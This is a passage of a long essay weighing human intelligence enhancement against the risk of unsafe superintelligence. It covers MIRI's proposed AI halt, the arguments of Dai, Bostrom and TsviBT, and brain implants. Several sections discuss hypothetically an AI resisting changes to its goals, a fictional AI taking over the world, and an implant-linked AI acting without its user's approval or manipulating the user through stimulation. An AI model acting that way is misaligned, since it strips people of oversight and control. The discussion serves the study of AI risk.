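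Suppose that without a safe-AI project, enhanced researchers would be ready in 38 years and unsafe AI would arrive in 40. The project draws enough people away from enhancement to delay it by two years, and its published ideas bring unsafe AI forward by one year. Unsafe AI then arrives after 39 years, one year before the enhanced researchers are ready. If the enhanced researchers would have been ready in 20 years, or in 70, the project would not change which came first. A project with these effects changes the order only when enhancement would otherwise have won by less than three years. Dai's reply is therefore sound if the race is close, but it gives little reason to think that it is.

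The harm also depends on what safety researchers study. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post suggested that they keep to subjects that do not help anyone build unsafe AI, such as the nature of ethics. Research on how to reason about mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved would be riskier, because any AI developer might use it. The participant doubted that researchers could keep such results secret for long.

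Later events partly support Dai's worry. People who feared unsafe AI founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, and both companies now compete to build the most capable systems. It is hard to tell how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result, since other companies were working on AI anyway. Enhancement research probably lost little, because few of these companies' engineers would otherwise have gone into genetics.

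### The problem that remains

Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem would still lie ahead even if enhancement came first. Like Dai, he did not believe that human intelligence would remain the upper limit forever, so at some point people would have to deal with a smarter-than-human mind for the first time. A greatly enhanced person would be such a mind, so enhancement strong enough to help with the problem could create a similar one. Yudkowsky doubted that a heavily altered brain would stay sane, and he feared that a malevolent enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

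One reader of Dai's post was less sure that people needed to hurry towards superintelligence. The reader suggested that if people with an IQ of about 250 could cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space, humanity might manage without general AI for a long time and then develop it in small, careful steps. Nobody knows what such people could do, but postponing general AI might be worthwhile because it would give people more time to work out how to make it safe, provided that nobody built an unsafe one in the meantime.

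In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was more hopeful about biology than Yudkowsky had been. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Possible methods included iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into a single generation, and removing the mutations found throughout present-day human genomes. He expected biological enhancement to succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technologies, whereas the path to AI was less clear. Even so, he thought most routes would probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

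Machines have higher limits than brains. In Bostrom's comparison, electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and they do not have to fit inside a skull. Programmers can also edit software and copy it as often as they like. *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, gives his formula for how quickly a system becomes more intelligent:

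rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom thought that better diet and public health soon run into high recalcitrance. Once children are well fed, for example, extra food does not make them cleverer. Enhanced people would also add to the optimisation power behind AI if they went into computer science.

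Bostrom accepted this consequence in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines and would bring forward the day when machines overtake them. He nevertheless called enhancing people first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence. On balance, he thought it better for more competent people to build and oversee the machines, even if superintelligence arrived somewhat sooner. He wanted better institutions as well as genetic enhancement, but thought some of the best mathematicians of his generation should start work on controlling AI without waiting for either.

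Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that someone would eventually have to make a machine superintelligence safe. The argument that enhancement merely postpones this problem is not enough to make enhancement a side issue, because enhanced people could help solve it if they are ready in time. Yudkowsky himself accepted that successful enhancement would make safe AI easier.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also came to a mixed verdict. They noted that better problem-solvers would find it easier both to develop dangerous technologies and to deal with them. They thought brain emulation was the most promising form of enhancement, because any remaining biological part would limit how fast a brain could run. A team of emulated researchers that ran at a thousand times normal speed could do about 83 years of thinking in a month, perhaps enough to work out how to make AI safe without cutting corners. But the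 team would also have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy.

They thought emulation research might lead to AI before it produced any emulations, and that AI would probably outperform emulated people at everything eventually. Emulations might still help control unsafe AIs until somebody could build safe ones. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) draws heavily on their survey and includes enhancement among the ways to reduce the risk, but cautions that enhancement would not help if the technology came after the first self-improving AI.

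Yudkowsky, who in 2006 thought a complete stop impossible, has since joined those who want to halt AI and enhance people in the meantime.

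## The case for halting AI first and enhancing humans meanwhile

Yudkowsky still expects AI to arrive long before enhancement can matter, but he no longer thinks people should accept that order. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. They consider enhancement the most promising use of the time gained. Their plan combines Dai's proposal with Yudkowsky's objection that enhancement would lose a race against AI, so it requires governments to stop the race first.

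### How Yudkowsky came to want a halt

MIRI began in 2000 with almost the opposite aim. According to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Until a few years ago, it had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement.

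That hope faded slowly. MIRI began a new alignment research programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares judged that it had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

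In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, which suggested that there was less time for research. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level general AI in nine years. But politicians and the public took the danger more seriously that year than MIRI had expected.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said he might allow AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that it wasn't trained on internet text and never reached the point of talking or planning. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

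He gave his reasons in an interview the next day. He had thought governments very unlikely to agree to a ban, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, so he hoped people could use a ban to make humans smarter. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans, and he listed enhancement among several long shots, along with brain emulation and using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising. He described this as what a saner planet would do, not as a prediction.

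By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Yudkowsky and Soares both believed by then that humans should not try to align a superintelligence at their current level of ability, and should leave the job to smarter people. In 2006 Yudkowsky had rejected waiting for enhanced people to do this because AI might arrive first. A halt removes that danger while it lasts, but the whole plan then depends on it.

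### The plan in order

*Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, lists the terms of the halt. Leading countries would sign a treaty against further AI progress. Anyone who gathered many AI chips would have to admit inspectors, and people without a licence could own only a few. The treaty would also ban research into training powerful AI with fewer chips. Its members would use the normal methods of arms control against countries that refused to comply, and as a last resort would bomb their data centres, even under threat of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these rules to last for decades, though not forever.

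Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement cannot replace the halt. On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It (*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*), they compare enhanced humans to horses fitted with 1908 machinery to compete with the Model T Ford. They say a mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would build one before the racing car existed, even with a twenty-year head start.

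The next step, explained in another online answer, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, is to enhance people modestly beyond the best scientists who have ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard about promising approaches from biotechnology researchers, and AI restricted to biology might speed up the work, but they think the plan's success is very uncertain. They are more confident that enhancement deserves far more money than it gets. They would raise people's intelligence slowly, start with people who are visibly altruistic, and have them work in a well-designed institution, because they accept that others could reasonably fear a grab for power.

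The enhanced researchers would then need time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many of them working for "a significant number of years or decades". Even people much smarter than Einstein would probably fail if they had to design a safe superintelligence during an arms race.

At the end of this period, the enhanced researchers would design the superintelligence deliberately. Engineers today largely choose a training method and let it adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. They can observe the behaviour but have no reliable way to check which goals produce it. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that some alignment problems may not appear until an AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, so its builders may have to solve them on the first attempt. To do that, they would have to understand how each part of the system shapes what it pursues. Nobody has such a design yet, and the plan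 relies on the enhanced researchers to find one.

### Alchemists and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares think part of the trouble with today's researchers is that, like alchemists, they cannot tell when they are wrong. Someone who knows how to turn lead into gold, by knocking particles out of the nuclei of lead atoms, should be able to tell that knowledge from a feeling of mystical insight. The alchemists could not, and they reliably believed theories that were wrong. Scientists still hold on to favourite theories until experiments have refuted them repeatedly, and some never give them up.

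Most sciences can tolerate this. A failed alchemy experiment kills the alchemist at worst, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who can recognise a bad solution before trying it.

A made-up example shows how much this ability matters. Suppose that one in a hundred proposed alignment methods would work, and that researchers always approve the good ones but also approve one in ten of the bad ones. Of a hundred proposals, they would approve about eleven, of which ten would fail, so an approved method would have only a 9% chance of working. If they approved only one in a thousand of the bad ones, the chance would rise to 91%. Producing more proposals would not raise the 9% chance, because the number of bad proposals would grow along with the number of good ones.

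Proponents of a halt cite Einstein as an example of a better way to do science. He worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before satellites carried clocks that ran at a slightly different rate from those on the ground. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might make such discoveries more often. They might notice when they were rationalising, correct for dozens of other flaws in their thinking, and reach the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident.

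*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that they are wrong about alchemists. Early modern alchemical texts are painfully specific about procedure, and Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy and physics in much the same tone. But if careful alchemists with detailed notes were still mistaken about what they could achieve, then care alone is not enough for today's researchers either.

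Newton is an awkward example for the plan, though, because he was one of the most able scientists who ever lived and still spent years on alchemy. Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life working unsuccessfully on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Both examples suggest that someone can be brilliant at finding true theories and still bad at recognising false ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why people need to surpass Newton and Einstein. But nobody has observed anyone at that level, so their claim that sound self-judgement appears there is a guess.

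If overconfidence is the main problem, there may also be easier remedies. An institution could pay rival teams to look for flaws in every proposal, and build only those that survived years of this scrutiny. This would catch some errors, but the teams might not be clever enough to see every flaw, and everyone might share the same blind spot.

### How much smarter, and for what work

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how many IQ points "one or two steps" would be. TsviBT's target is many people at +7 SD, or an IQ of 205. If von Neumann's IQ was about 180, the lowest figure Dai allowed, that target is 25 points above his, or a little under 2 SD. The two proposals therefore roughly agree.

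TsviBT thinks that making AI safe will probably require answers to philosophical problems that living humans cannot solve in the time available, perhaps some decades. A talent search cannot help, since probably nobody alive is at the level TsviBT has in mind. TsviBT would not aim higher than 7 SD, because every change to the process that creates humans carries risks, and going further would add unnecessary risk. But TsviBT cannot measure how hard the philosophical problems are, so 5 SD might be enough, or no human brain might be.

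TsviBT is convinced that producing such people is "the only way forward for humanity", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement one of many options and want people to explore several others that do not involve AI.

Dai, who argued in 2011 for enhancing people before building AI, now thinks the best bet is to encourage a pause in AI together with genetic enhancement. The enhanced people would work on AI safety, especially metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell good philosophical answers from bad ones. They could then hand the remaining philosophical problems to a superintelligence, or decide then what to do instead. When Dai first heard of superintelligence, it appealed partly because it might solve such problems, and Dai next wondered how to make sure it solved them correctly.

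This matters for safety because people have no experiment that exposes a wrong answer in ethics the way a collapse exposes a badly designed bridge. If a superintelligence persuaded people of a mistaken theory about what makes life worth living, they might rebuild the world around it and never discover the mistake. Dai therefore wants people to know how to judge such answers before relying on a machine for them.

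Philosophers have worked for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a method. Dai's plan makes sense if they have lacked the intelligence to find one. It would fail if philosophical questions have no answers that all careful thinkers would accept, since smarter people might then just disagree in more sophisticated ways.

### Would a long halt make enhancement unnecessary?

A thirty-year halt on AI would give unenhanced researchers thirty years to work on alignment. One commenter on MIRI's update thought they might solve the technical problem within ten years, or at least become much less confused about it. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried to find original approaches, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions.

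The commenter compared the field to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought must carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time. Progress came suddenly once Einstein abandoned those notions. If alignment is in a similar state, it might be better to pay a thousand people with different assumptions to work on it than to wait for a generation of geniuses.

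The comparison is imperfect because physicists could test relativity safely, whereas nobody can safely test an alignment method on a superintelligence that might escape. A thousand new researchers would produce more proposals, but someone would still have to tell which one was right. But alignment and enhancement research require mostly different people, so both could continue during a long halt. Enhancement is then insurance against ordinary researchers failing. The case for it gets weaker if they make real progress and stronger if decades pass without any.

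Other critics doubt that a halt is necessary. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on their assumption that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from each generation before they build the next. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap, but she disagrees. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI that researchers can safely study and AI that could kill everyone. He suggests that tighter security and constant monitoring of AI systems by other AI systems could do some good without a halt.

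In a story in the book, an AI called Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when it begins to take over the world. People used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, after a series of steadily stronger models from several companies, and no AI has taken over. This supports Collier's picture of how AI has improved so far. But it is weak evidence about whether safety methods that work on these models will still work on much more capable ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

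### A permanent ban

Émile Torres attacks the plan in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but wants a permanent ban, arguing that nobody will ever be able to control one. Torres quotes Yampolskiy, who compares the search for lasting control over a system that keeps rewriting itself to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

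That comparison may be too pessimistic. In *The Problem*, MIRI points out that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal. This makes a badly aligned AI hard to correct. It also means a well-aligned AI would try to stay aligned as it rewrote itself, though whether it would succeed is unknown.

A permanent ban also has to survive much longer than a temporary one. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years but a 5% chance of lasting three hundred. Dai's argument that a world without superintelligence cannot last indefinitely also applies to a permanent ban. Even if a permanent ban eventually collapsed, it would give people as much time as a temporary ban of the same length, and it would not oblige anyone to build a superintelligence at the end.

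Torres's more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares want posthuman beings to replace the human species, which Torres calls "digital eugenics". Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their existence, though he denied that people face this choice. MIRI has also said that it would be an enormous tragedy never to develop superintelligence. These statements are good evidence that Yudkowsky sees the halt as temporary and hopes for a radically different future. They are weaker evidence against modest enhancement, because people could support it while rejecting everything he wants to happen afterwards.

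### Large training runs and cheap ideas

Inspectors can find a large training run because it uses tens of thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, but they cannot easily find a researcher thinking about a better training method. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023 that if governments limited the size of training runs, AI would keep improving, though more slowly, as researchers learned to do more with each chip.

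According to Collier, the book proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Suppose that a dangerous AI would need 32,000 such chips today. That number would have to halve about twelve times to fall within the limit. If better methods halve it every year, someone could train the same AI within the limit after about twelve years. If each halving takes three years, it would take about thirty-six. A child born at the start of the halt would be twelve in the first case and thirty-six in the second, so a limit on chips may be enough only if research also slows down.

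This is why the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers research as well as hardware. A ban would drive most of this research out of companies and universities, and fewer good people would enter an illegal field. But a government could continue in secret, and anyone could use existing AI models to look for better methods. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations see such policies as impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Alexander is more hopeful about enforcement, because major countries have set up arms control regimes before when they agreed on the aim. He thinks the hard part is getting them to agree.

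Some enhancement research might also weaken the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if neuroscientists began decoding how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-finished results first. TsviBT thinks that even partial success in brain emulation could be a major and extremely dangerous advance in AI, because an emulated brain need not fit inside a skull, although MIRI's 2024 update had named emulation as a possible route to smarter researchers. Genetic methods fit a halt better, since an AI developer could learn almost nothing about how to build a mind from a list of gene variants linked to intelligence.

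### A halt without a plan for its use

TsviBT holds that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a human's). If nobody can solve alignment and every halt eventually fails, a halt only postpones the catastrophe. This argument undervalues the delay, because billions of people would live through the extra years and researchers without enhanced intelligence might still find an answer. But it shows why campaigners for a halt need some idea of what should happen during it.

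Soares has suggested another reason to pair the halt with enhancement. Regulators would find it hard to tell when humanity knew enough to build a superintelligence safely, so they might lift a ban too early or never lift it. Progress in enhancement is easier to judge, because regulators can see whether enhanced people are healthy and do outstanding work. Mistakes in enhancement are also much less likely to kill everyone else. Regulators would still have to decide whether to trust the enhanced researchers when they said they had a safe design.

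Alexander observes that the book only weakly suggests using the time for enhancement. Its website discusses the idea more, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a political reason not to make enhancement a condition of the halt. Many people who would support a treaty against superintelligence dislike the idea of engineering smarter children. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore invite opponents of enhancement to join them in stopping AI and to argue about the rest later.

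Support for the halt also has to last through news of progress on alignment. One commenter on MIRI's update warned that if campaigners base their whole case on the difficulty of alignment, they will lose credibility when researchers appear to make progress, whether or not the progress is real. Researchers would probably announce such progress many times over several decades.

### What is on offer in late 2026

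Governments and companies are now discussing measures they would hardly have considered when Yudkowsky wrote in TIME. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

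In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) then proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture".

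Amodei wants time to test a model before it speeds up further research. Ninety days is a sensible wait for that, but nobody could raise and train a new generation of scientists in that time. It would take 81 such waits to add up to a twenty-year halt, and AI would keep improving between them.

The proposals could still make a later halt easier. If governments will not agree to stop AI now, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical tools that would let them stop it once they decided to. Inspectors inside companies, legal power to block a training run, and international tools for slowing development would be parts of this switch. Governments would still have to agree to use it and then to maintain the halt for decades.

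## The case for keeping pace with AI through brain implants

Advocates of merging with machines expect people to join with AI gradually, through devices that connect the brain to a computer, so that humans become more capable as machines do. They do not ask governments to stop AI.

### Merging by small steps

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has held this view for decades. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he predicts that AI will pass human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its top layer to digital neurons in the cloud. The skull would then no longer limit the size of a mind, and he predicts that human intelligence will have grown a millionfold by 2045. In an earlier interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that people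 would get there through "thousands of little steps", each a new product slightly better than the last. He does not see AI as a rival, because he thinks tools have been part of humanity since someone first used a stick to reach a higher branch.

Kurzweil's dates are a problem for anyone who hopes that merging with AI will protect people from it. If AI passes humans in 2029 and the brain link arrives in the late 2030s, people will live alongside superhuman machines for most of a decade before they can merge with them.

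Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so a merge between humans and AI is probably the best outcome available. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts and then loads the operating system.

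Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million to develop brain-computer interfaces. Another founder, Alex Blania, explained his motive in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. If very capable AI is coming, he said, people need a way to use it to become more creative and understand things better. He considers a brain-computer interface that does this as important as the AI itself.

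Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with a similar long-term aim, which he calls symbiosis with AI. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he pointed out that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and he feared that AI might do the same to humans. He also hoped that brain implants would spread intelligence widely so that nobody could monopolize it.

### The bandwidth argument

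Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information that a link carries per second. In a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he argued that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words or symbols in a day. An AI might communicate at a trillion bits per second. He said even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence, because to the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".

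In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil called phones "a little slow" and said that people would like answers to appear in their thoughts without having to type. On this view, a faster link between brain and machine would let a person use machine intelligence as easily as their own memory.

Musk's figure is too low for this purpose. It counts each word as one bit, though choosing one word among thousands conveys several, and it averages over hours when people are asleep or have nothing to say. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a measurement of about 39 bits per second for people who are speaking. The rate is similar across 17 languages because languages with faster syllables carry less information per syllable. This hints that speech is limited by how fast people can form and follow sentences rather than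 how fast they can move their tongues.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while a person's behaviour expresses only about ten. If they are right, the brain already discards nearly everything it receives, and an implant that delivered information faster would mostly give it more to discard. The researchers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the low figure applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. An implant might therefore let someone control a complicated robot body very well, but the low figure would still apply to understanding an AI and deciding what it should do, because both are deliberate thought.

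Musk hoped in 2024 that implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years. Even then, a person with an implant would communicate a million times more slowly than the trillion-bit-per-second AI he describes.

### How implants work

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses. An electrode close enough to a neuron can pick up these pulses, and software can learn which patterns go with which intended movements. Ashlee Vance describes the surgery for Neuralink's implant in LIFE magazine's *The Merge*. A surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry electrodes and connect to a quarter-sized device that sends signals wirelessly to a computer, so the user can move a cursor by thinking of moving it.

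The best evidence about daily use comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. They studied a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech, with wires running through the skin to computers on a cart. When he tries to speak, the system does the following:

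1. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting.
2. A language model turns the sequence of sounds into the most likely words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
3. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can read them aloud.

Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% right at about 50 words per minute when he only mouthed them. In ordinary conversation, he rated 53% of sentences as completely right at the first attempt.

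This is a remarkable result for someone who could barely communicate. But the implant detects brain signals for moving the mouth, not finished thoughts, so he still has to compose each sentence and try to say it.

### How fast they are

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* compares two earlier speech implants with ordinary ways of communicating. Both implants got about a quarter of the words wrong at the speeds in this table, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

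| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Silent reading | about 240 |
| Conversation | 160 |
| Speech implant with a 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 |
| Speech implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 |
| Card and colleagues' participant, everyday use | 56 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |

Speech implants are therefore faster than typing on a phone but less than half as fast as talking. They also send words out of the brain but put nothing into it, so a user still takes in information by reading and listening. Some other implants do produce simple sensations, such as touch.

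Few people have implants of this kind. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites one count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another of 214 patients under a broader definition. Neuralink had put implants in more than 30 people by November 2026. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before seeking approval to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

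Nobody has shown that an implant improves reasoning in a healthy person. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* covers 41 studies in which researchers tried to restore communication, using volunteers who had paralysis, epilepsy or movement disorders. Musk wants to begin with such patients because the benefit to them justifies the risk of surgery. He wants to offer enhancement once thousands of people have used the device safely for years.

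Other companies hope to avoid putting wires into the brain. Merge Labs is exploring ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres deep, whereas today's most ambitious electrodes reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across, a space that holds dozens of neurons. The company wants to add proteins to neurons so that their activity shows up more clearly. This would probably require gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

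Kurzweil joined another company, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which a cap with magnetic coils would control inside the brain. So far the company has experimented on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working model.

### More data and faster thought

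Neuralink's implant can already send about one million bits per second by radio, while its electrodes produce about 200 million bits of raw data each second, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). But these bits describe electrical activity around the electrodes, and the user still makes only a few choices per second about where the cursor should go.

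Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states that software can identify from them, and the messages a person can choose and confirm. Adding electrodes greatly increases what the device can record but does much less to increase what the person can choose and confirm. Someone skilled at solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, while the nerves and muscles of the hand handle the details of each movement. Recording those details would not help the person decide any faster.

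Better implants can still save time by making fewer mistakes and predicting the user's next word. Jiang also admits that nobody knows whether the brain forms plans faster than speech and movement can express them. If it does, Musk could be partly right. The existing estimates cannot rule out this possibility because they all come from people using ordinary bodies.

### Screens, skills and slow brains

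Yudkowsky and Soares make a simpler objection on If Anyone Builds It. Screens already send information from the internet into the brain, and human vision is very good at absorbing written words. To beat reading, an implant would have to both deliver new knowledge and fit it into the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills.

Someone can photograph every page of a physics textbook in a few minutes and still be unable to do physics. To load the knowledge directly into a brain, engineers would need to know how the brain stores it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists are still far from decoding this format. Brains may not even share a format. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought each brain represents concepts in its own way, so copying them from one brain to another seemed infeasible.

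Physical skills are even harder to copy. Jiang points out that a pattern of brain activity from one pianist would have to suit another person's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulating the brain might help people learn the piano faster, but they would still have to practise.

A fast link also does not make the brain think faster. Suppose an engineer spends an hour on a problem, with ten minutes of reading and typing and fifty of thinking. A perfect link that eliminated the ten minutes would make the engineer 1.2 times as fast. An AI that doubled its speed every year would make the same gain in about three months, then keep improving. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what use it is for a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI can control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

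They make the same point by comparing enhanced humans to mechanical horses. To make a horse as fast as a racing car, an engineer needs a powerful engine and a way to attach it to the animal without killing it, whereas the car needs only the engine and some wheels. The car therefore comes first, and each better engine improves the car sooner than the horse. Similarly, AI developers can use a better AI immediately, while implant makers have to connect it to a brain and show that the operation is safe.

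The comparison with cars is a good argument against the hope of matching AI's ability. It is less decisive about control, because drivers control cars without being able to run as fast. But they do so with a steering wheel, which works because a car has no aims of its own.

### Which part does the thinking?

If someone with a fast link to an AI solved a problem that no unaided human could, one could measure the person's contribution by disconnecting them and seeing how much worse the AI does alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for some years, but the human partner now adds almost nothing. A commenter on *SRG 4* expected the same of organisations that combine people with ever better AI, since most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. Another replied that the human would be the master and the AI the servant. That is true only if the AI obeys, so the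 alignment problem would still need to be solved.

Kurzweil himself told WNYC Studios that the non-biological part of human intelligence "will predominate". If that part is an AI that a company has trained, connecting it to a brain does not change its goals. Altman's hope for one team depends on shared goals, which an implant does not provide. An implant that can also stimulate neurons would give a badly aligned AI a new way to influence its user.

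Speed also conflicts with control. If the AI proposes a thousand actions per second and its user can consider only one, the pair must either slow to the user's pace or let the AI carry out the other 999 without approval. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to help by interpreting the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. The user would then have fewer decisions to confirm, but the AI would be deciding what the user would have wanted.

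Musk has the best answer to the question of who does the thinking, because he accepts that the machine may do most of it. He suggests that humans could be its "source of will". The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with basic drives such as hunger and sex. Yet the cortex spends much of its effort satisfying those drives. Computers could be a third layer that serves the other two, so the brain would direct computers more intelligent than itself.

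This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and an animal whose cortex ignored hunger would starve. An AI has no such reason to serve its user. Musk describes his third layer as what might happen "in a benign scenario", so he assumes that the AI is already well disposed. Even then, an AI that only tried to make the limbic system happy might find it easiest to stimulate the right neurons, much like the superintelligence that keeps contented people in jars.

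People also do not need much bandwidth to supply the will, since they can type what they want. A fast link might help when they cannot put what they want into words. Jiang notes that implants could detect emotions and the brain's own error signals, and an AI might use these to learn that a plan disturbs someone before they can explain why. This could help with alignment, but people do not endorse all their reactions, so the AI would still need to ask them.

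Kurzweil's idea of digital neurons is a more ambitious answer. If they started out blank and learned from one person's brain over many years, their thinking might become that person's own. The danger would then be that the person's values changed as the digital part grew, rather than that a separate AI had different aims. Nobody knows how to build such neurons, and TsviBT objects that programmers do not know how a computer should process a brain's signals to help it think.

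TsviBT would therefore rather connect neurons to other neurons. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests it matters for intelligence. Electrodes might add more long-distance connections within one brain, or create them between two people. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and TsviBT guesses that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might take only about a hundredth as many connections and could be feasible soon, though TsviBT is not sure it would make them much better at philosophy. In either case human brains would do the thinking, so the result might be a better alignment researcher, but not one who could keep pace with AI running in a data centre.

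## How far biology could raise human intelligence

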